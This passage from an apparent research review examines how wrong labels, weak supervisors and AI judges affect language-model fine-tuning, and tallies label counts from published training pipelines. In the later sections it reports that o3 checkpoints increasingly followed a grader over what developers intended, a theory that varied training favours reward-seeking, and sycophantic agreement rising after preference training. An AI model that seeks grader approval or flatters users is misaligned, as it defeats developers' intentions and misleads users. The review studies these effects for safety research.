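The loss grew steadily, from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%. These rates are not comparable with flip rates, because a random flip rewards a different answer each time, while a wrong key rewards the same mistake on every attempt. The wrong keys in this dataset were also the model's own earlier mistakes, so they were easy for it to reproduce. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as keys instead, the model's final score was lower than its starting score.

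They also tried five newer training algorithms with half of the answer keys wrong. One of the algorithms assumes random errors and was given the true error rate. All five models finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below a model trained with the basic algorithm on clean data. Correcting for random errors evidently does not fix errors that depend on the question.

Real annotation errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them (62%). Five base models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. Both training sets had 600 examples, so the comparison does not show whether a larger set of uncorrected examples could have matched the 600 corrected ones.

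### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

Luo and colleagues simulated both random and systematic label errors. When flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, ordinary DPO ended 34 degrees from the target, compared with 22 degrees for random flips at the same rates. The best robust method reduced the 34-degree error only to 32 degrees, while corrected labels reduced it to 9.

*When Human Preferences Flip* reports the same weakness in language models. As the share of input-dependent flips rose, the accuracy of every standard method fell sharply on both datasets, and DPO was among the most sensitive. A method that learns to predict which labels are wrong lost less accuracy, but it depends on a correct model of the errors, which a developer cannot easily check.

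Learned reward models make errors of this kind because their mistakes follow patterns in the answers. El Mansouri and colleagues used two reward models as checkers for GSM8K. They estimated the models' error rates on a sample in which they had corrupted half of the correct answers.

| Checker | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-based reward model | 0.46 | 72.6% | 64.0% |
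| AceMath reward model | 0.59 | 70.9% | 52.5% |
| Random flips | 0.50 | 65.9% | 53.0% |

The reward model with the higher J trained both students less well. Li and Cai's theorem about equally accurate supervisors allows for this result. Another possible reason is that the estimates of J are inaccurate because deliberately corrupted answers differ from the students' real mistakes.

Lv and colleagues trained students on open-ended questions, using reward models from a single family that differed in accuracy. Students trained with an 85%-accurate reward model won only 4% more comparisons than they lost against students trained with a 75%-accurate one. With a 65%-accurate reward model, the students became much worse. If the errors were random, these accuracies would multiply the number of examples needed by about 2, 4 and 11. The students' results follow the same order, but we can't tell from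 this experiment how much of the difference came from a weaker signal and how much from students learning the reward models' biases.

### The founding weak-to-strong experiment

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues tested whether a student could overcome its supervisor's errors. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, is

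(student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The tasks were 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles, and the human preference comparisons used for ChatGPT's reward model. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a loss term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the result depended heavily on the supervisor, and students of the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap.

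Preference labels, which are the closest to alignment fine-tuning, gave the worst results. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. A linear reward has no plateau, so a long search is an unlikely explanation. It seems more likely that the supervisor's labels differed from the raters' in ways that the student could easily learn.

The same task showed the rise and fall described in the fifth prediction. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the true preferences peaked partway through the first epoch, then declined as it fitted the weak labels. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to find the peak, so they did not count stopping there as a valid method, but a developer with some clean labels could use it.

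### Learning which weak labels to trust

A developer can also try to remove the wrong labels before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network that uses the teacher's internal activations to predict whether the teacher's answer is correct. They trained it on one labelled benchmark, applied it to another, and kept only the weak labels with the highest scores. The results below are averages over five sets of multiple-choice questions. The OLMo2 students learned from a teacher with 43% accuracy and the Qwen3 students from one with 53%.

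| Student | Before training | Randomly chosen weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

All four students were far more accurate than their teachers before training, so the useful comparison is with each student's own starting accuracy. By that measure, filtering gave almost the full benefit of correct labels. For OLMo2-13B, it raised the gain from 0.9 to 7.1 points.

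The Qwen students made most of their gains without filtering, even though about half of their teacher's answers were wrong. Some of these gains may come from learning the answer format, as in the mathematics experiments.

Filtering works here mainly because it removes wrong labels. On these tasks, 98% of the retained labels from the Qwen teacher were correct, so the students had few wrong labels to overcome. On competition mathematics, where only 69% of the retained labels were correct, filtering helped less, raising the share of the possible gain that Qwen3-8B achieved from 84% to 91%.

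The method still needs clean labels to train the filter, but they can come from a related task that has plenty of them. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the filter became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. The method may therefore help developers little if they have no clean labels from a similar task.

### Weak labels at different stages of pretraining

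If a student's advantage comes from pretraining, it should appear only after enough pretraining. Yao and colleagues tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which also contains their theorem about a basin around the target. The students were 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and their supervisors had about one billion parameters. Only the later checkpoints beat their supervisors. Success also correlated with the accuracy of linear probes.

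This is good evidence that the student's advantage depends on what it learned in pretraining. It does not test the search phase, because the students were linear classifiers on frozen features. Training such a classifier is a convex problem with no plateau. An early checkpoint therefore fails because its features do not separate the classes well enough. The correlation with probe accuracy is also partly a result of the setup, since the probe and the student are both linear classifiers on the same network's activations.

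Testing the search phase would require training the whole network from each checkpoint and counting the labels needed to reach a fixed accuracy. The single-index theory predicts that this count would fall steeply with more pretraining if k is 3 or more, and hardly at all if k is 1.

### Too many labels from a teacher

Distillation trains a student language model to reproduce a teacher model's predictions, usually its full probabilities for the next word. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) as the first evidence at this scale that extra teacher labels can remove a student's advantage over its teacher. A stronger student could outperform its teacher when it had a limited number of teacher-labelled examples. With many more, it overfitted to the teacher and its advantage shrank towards zero, despite its much greater capacity.

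This agrees with the upper end of the intermediate range in linear models, where the student becomes a copy of its teacher. In both cases the harm is limited, because a perfect copy is no worse than the teacher. A student that started out better than its teacher can still become much worse, and a developer would not notice this by measuring the student's agreement with the teacher, because that agreement keeps increasing.

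Next-word probabilities carry far more information than a yes-or-no preference, so a student can probably copy a teacher from far fewer examples in distillation than in preference training. The point at which extra labels start to hurt in one therefore does not apply to the other.

### When two rules fit the same labels

Even perfect labels may not determine what a model learns. Suppose v and u are different directions, but no training input has a component along u − v. Then v·x equals u·x for every input, and both rules predict every label equally well. Each SGD update is a multiple of an input, so apart from rescaling, training never moves w along u − v. More labels of the same kind therefore cannot change the learner's initial bias toward one rule or the other.

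When the grader in reinforcement learning rewards what the developer wants, a model can score well either by trying to do what its developers intend or by trying to please the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated these aims using versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Versions from later in training followed the grader more often.

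In the simplest version of the single-index model, the starting point would have determined the preference between the two rules. Here the preference shifted during training, so the rules cannot have been exactly equivalent. Wherever a grader rewards something the developers did not intend, pleasing the grader earns slightly more reward than doing what the developers intended, and a small but consistent difference can add up over a long run. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiment covers one run of one model, and teaching a model new beliefs may itself change how it behaves.

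*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) develops a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if a developer spreads the same training over 100 environments instead of one, a trick that works in only one of them gets a hundredth of the practice, while a strategy that works everywhere still gets all of it.

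Varied training environments normally discourage bad shortcuts because they break accidental links between a shortcut and the right answer. They do not discourage reward-seeking if the reward in every environment depends on a grader's approval. The labels that could help are those for cases where the grader and the developers disagree, and someone other than the grader has to supply them.

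## What the records of real training pipelines show

Most of the experiments above used no more than a few tens of thousands of labels. Developers of released models have used far more, and several have published the number and sources of their labels.

### From human rankings to AI labels

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the contractors wrote examples of good answers, called demonstrations, for about 13,000 prompts. They also ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts.

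Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the total number of comparisons was between 200,000 and 1.2 million. These comparisons overlap, because a rater who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. When the researchers trained on them as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, so they grouped all the comparisons for one prompt into a single update.

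*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta set aside millions of demonstrations from other sources in favour of a smaller, better set of its own, and stopped after collecting 27,540. In a check of 180 examples, the model's answers were often as good as the annotators', so Meta shifted its effort to comparisons and collected more than 1.4 million.

Later developers mostly replaced human raters with models. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had GPT-4o score four answers to each prompt (*Tulu 3*, 2024). The best answer became the preferred one in the pair, and a random lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) puts the cost at about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or under four cents each. Human labels at a dollar or more each would have cost at least $271,000.

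For many pairs of answers in *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 used no judge and assumed that the answer from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters was better than the one from a version with 0.6 billion. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 125,000 such pairs in the data for Olmo 3's chat model, along with 125,000 that GPT-4.1 judged and 10,000 longer conversations.

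According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek prompted its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to produce 66,000 preference pairs, and trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts whose answers were labeled "safe" or "unsafe". *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives the number of demonstrations, most of which were correct solutions by an earlier checkpoint of the same model. The counts for OLMo 2 1B come from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026).

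| Model | Year | Demonstrations | Preference comparisons | Who or what chose the winner | Use of the comparisons | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | About 13,000 | Rankings for 33,000 prompts; number of pairs not disclosed | People | Reward model | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Llama 2-Chat | 2023 | 27,540 | 1,418,091, plus about 1.5 million public ones | People, for Meta's own data | Reward models | *Llama 2* |
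| Tülu 3 | 2024 | 939,344 | 271,409 (8B model); 334,302 (70B) | GPT-4o | DPO | *Tulu 3* |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2025 | 866,138 | 378,301 | AI judge | DPO | *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | About 800,000 | 66,000 | DeepSeek-V3 | Reward model | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 2025 | 2,268,468 | 200,000 | Rule that the larger model wins | DPO | *Olmo 3* |
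| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2025 | 2,152,112 | 259,922 | The same rule, and GPT-4.1 | DPO | *Olmo 3* |

Developers of closed models often publish none of these figures. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, OpenAI withheld details of how it built its dataset.

People still supply some preferences. NVIDIA trained the reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) partly on a subset of 140,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) mentions newly collected preference data. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) learned from 82,000 pairs, some public and some in-house.

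Reinforcement learning adds labels that the table leaves out. For Tülu 3, Ai2 graded about 100,000 responses to 29,946 prompts with checkable answers. For Olmo 3's reasoning model, it used 104,869 prompts. Ai2 later extended the 32B model's run from 750 to 2,300 steps on the same prompts, and scores were still rising when Ai2 ran out of computing power.

### What changed with more data

The accuracy of Meta's reward models kept improving as weekly batches of comparisons arrived, and had not levelled off by the end. Ai2 found a similar benefit for Tülu 3 as long as the new pairs came with new prompts. When Ai2 instead made 383,000 pairs from the same 64,000 prompts by pairing the existing answers differently, the model was on average no better than with 64,000 pairs. The theorems count independent examples, and pairs that share a prompt and answers are not independent.

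Olmo 3 is a rare case where the developer, Ai2, reports that more preference data did harm. When Ai2 trained on pairs labelled by the larger-model rule, scores on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stalled or fell. Scores on a mathematics competition were still rising at that point. This pattern resembles the rise and fall predicted for weak labels. But Ai2 favours another explanation, that DPO can push a model too far even when the labels are right, and nobody measured accuracy on trusted preference labels.

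The gap in quality between the two answers also mattered. When two answers are almost equally good, the label is close to random and gives little information about the target direction. Ai2 tried to improve its older preference data with a newer judge and better models to write the answers, but the average score stayed at about 55.5. It rose to 57.4 once the researchers always included answers from weak models and rejected the worst answer, and to 60.4 once they added the rule-based pairs.

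The same data was also biased. In a fifth of the unfiltered rule-based pairs, the preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, so Ai2 capped the difference at 100 tokens in its chat data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that Olmo 3 7B agreed sycophantically more than twice as often after preference training as before it. Training on rule-based pairs alone led to more sycophantic agreement than training on GPT-judged pairs alone. This is good evidence that a systematic error can survive a quarter of a million labels, but not that adding more labels would leave the error unchanged.

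### From agreement to a flip rate

None of these pipelines has a known flip rate, but some developers measured how often annotators agree. In the InstructGPT project, contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues compare these rates with 73% among researchers in an earlier project on summaries.

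Suppose two annotators each err independently with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

A = (1 − p)² + p² = 1 − 2p(1 − p).

Rearranging gives (1 − 2p)² = 2A − 1, and therefore

p = ½·(1 − √(2A − 1)).

For A = 0.73, 2A − 1 is 0.46 and its square root is 0.68, so p is about 0.16. Random errors multiply the number of labels needed by 1/(2A − 1), which is about 2.2 here.

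Two more recent sources allow the same calculation. *TaP* (2025) compared annotators on 300 preference pairs, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checked whether an answer broke a stated rule.

| Task | Agreement between people | Implied p | Agreement between people and AI judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT, training contractors | 72.6% | 0.16 | – |
| InstructGPT, second group | 77.3% | 0.13 | – |
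| Preference pairs in *TaP* | Nearly 80% | 0.11 | About 80%, and up to 90.3% |
| Rule violations in *EUDAIMONIA* | 88.9% | 0.06 | 86.7% |

If a person errs at rate p and an AI judge at rate q, their agreement rate A satisfies 2A − 1 = (1 − 2p)(1 − 2q). The last row therefore implies an error rate of about 8% for the judge, compared with 6% for people. With only 90 comparisons between people, that difference could easily be due to chance.

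AI judges also agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with each other in *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test in which annotators marked answers to riddles. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.80 between people and 0.79 to 0.81 between people and judges.

The InstructGPT reward model gives a rough check on these error rates. It predicted the choices of contractors in its training group 72.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as the contractors agreed with one another. If their errors were random with p = 0.16, a perfect model would have scored 84%, and the earlier formula for noisy test labels implies that the reward model was right about 83% of the time, about as often as a single contractor. Its score fell only to 69.6% on contractors outside its training group.

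### Why the conversion can fail

Shared biases make labels look cleaner than they are. Two annotators who both judge by the tilted direction in the earlier example are wrong on the same 15% of pairs. If they make no other mistakes, they always agree, and the formula gives p = 0. If each also flips 16% of their labels at random, they agree 73% of the time and the formula gives p = 0.16, but each is wrong 26% of the time.

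OpenAI chose its contractors partly for how often they agreed with its researchers, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Both practices can make labels consistent by spreading one group's habits. OpenAI did not screen the second group of contractors, and they still agreed more often, so screening was probably not the main source of agreement.

AI judges share errors. In *CulturalRiddles*, two judges had about two-thirds of their errors in common, and together they accepted 9% of the answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which means the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Using judges from different companies may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated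 errors even between two different kinds of judge.

This also casts doubt on one reassuring result from Tülu 3. Ai2 trained models on labels from five AI judges, using the same 10,000 prompts, and the models' average scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3. Either the judges' errors hardly matter or all five judges make similar errors.

Agreement can also be low when nobody is wrong. Suppose 84% of raters want short answers, 16% want long ones, and no rater makes a mistake. Two random raters will agree 73% of the time, and the formula gives an error rate of 16% when the true rate is zero. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that treats such disagreement as a sign of ambiguity or differing values. Ouyang and colleagues also doubted that a model should always follow the average rater.

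*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports an extreme case. One AI judge's scores for 1,600 summaries correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' scores, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' scores. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, yet the experts' scores predicted them no better than the judge's did. The two groups seem to have applied different standards, and a flip rate calculated within either group would not show this difference.

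Finally, the formula assumes the same error rate on every pair. Suppose half the pairs are clear cases and half are near-ties, and annotators agree on 96% of the clear cases and 50% of the near-ties. Overall agreement is again 73%, but the annotators' error rate on the clear cases is 2%, and the near-ties have no meaningful right answer. Meta's safety reward model shows a similar spread. It matched annotators on 94% of the pairs where they called one response "significantly better" and on 55% of the closest pairs. As explained earlier, errors on near-ties do relatively little harm.

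A single person can be inconsistent too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. In PRISM, the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. The prompts were not identical, so some of the differences may have been justified.

### Comparing the counts with the predictions

With p = 0.16 and 500 effective directions, the estimate for an easy target (k = 1) is about 1,100 labels, leaving out the unknown constant. With 10,000 directions it is about 22,000. The preference datasets in the table run from 66,000 pairs to more than a million, or between 3 and roughly 1,000 times these estimates. The constant could explain the gap, but so could a hard target. For k = 3, 500 directions and a starting overlap of 0.05, the estimate is about 440,000.

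The counts are better evidence about the effect of parameter count. Ai2 gave the 70B version of Tülu 3 only 23% more preference pairs than the 8B version, so the 70B model had about one pair for every 200,000 parameters. This supports the prediction that the number of labels needed depends on the effective dimension rather than the parameter count, although Ai2 chose both dataset sizes without looking for the smallest that would work.

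The records contain little evidence about plateaus. When Ai2 applied reinforcement learning directly to the Olmo 3 base model, mathematics scores rose sharply in the first couple of hundred steps and slowly after that, with no early plateau. This is limited evidence against the prediction, because the prediction concerns training on fixed labels rather than reinforcement learning, and Ai2 had designed the base model's training data to support reasoning.

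These pipelines don't allow a stricter test, partly because developers train for many goals at once. Olmo 3's demonstrations cover chat, mathematics, science, programming, safety and languages other than English. Ai2 kept at least part of every source it tested, because each generally helped on at least one benchmark. The total of two million examples therefore doesn't show how many any one behaviour needs, and it is consistent with LIMA, which taught a chat style with 1,000 examples.

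Most InstructGPT comparisons received only one label because more would have cost too much. According to the theory, one label per comparison is also the right choice when fresh prompts are plentiful, but it leaves the error rate of most of the data unknown.

Heavy filtering makes the final counts hard to interpret. Ai2 removed incomplete reasoning, repetitive text and programs that failed tests. For the 7B reasoning model, it also discarded reinforcement learning prompts that the model already solved in more than 62.5% of attempts. The remaining examples are cleaner and more informative than a random sample, so a developer who copied only the dataset size might get a much worse result.

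Developers also rarely publish what happens with less data. Ai2 did train on subsets of Tülu 3's demonstrations and found that the full set gave the best overall performance, but that result does not show how few examples would have performed nearly as well. For preference data, Ai2 tuned dataset size and learning rate together and chose among the runs using benchmark scores and informal tests. Publishing every run from such a search, with its accuracy on a small set of trusted labels, would provide most of the missing evidence with little extra work.
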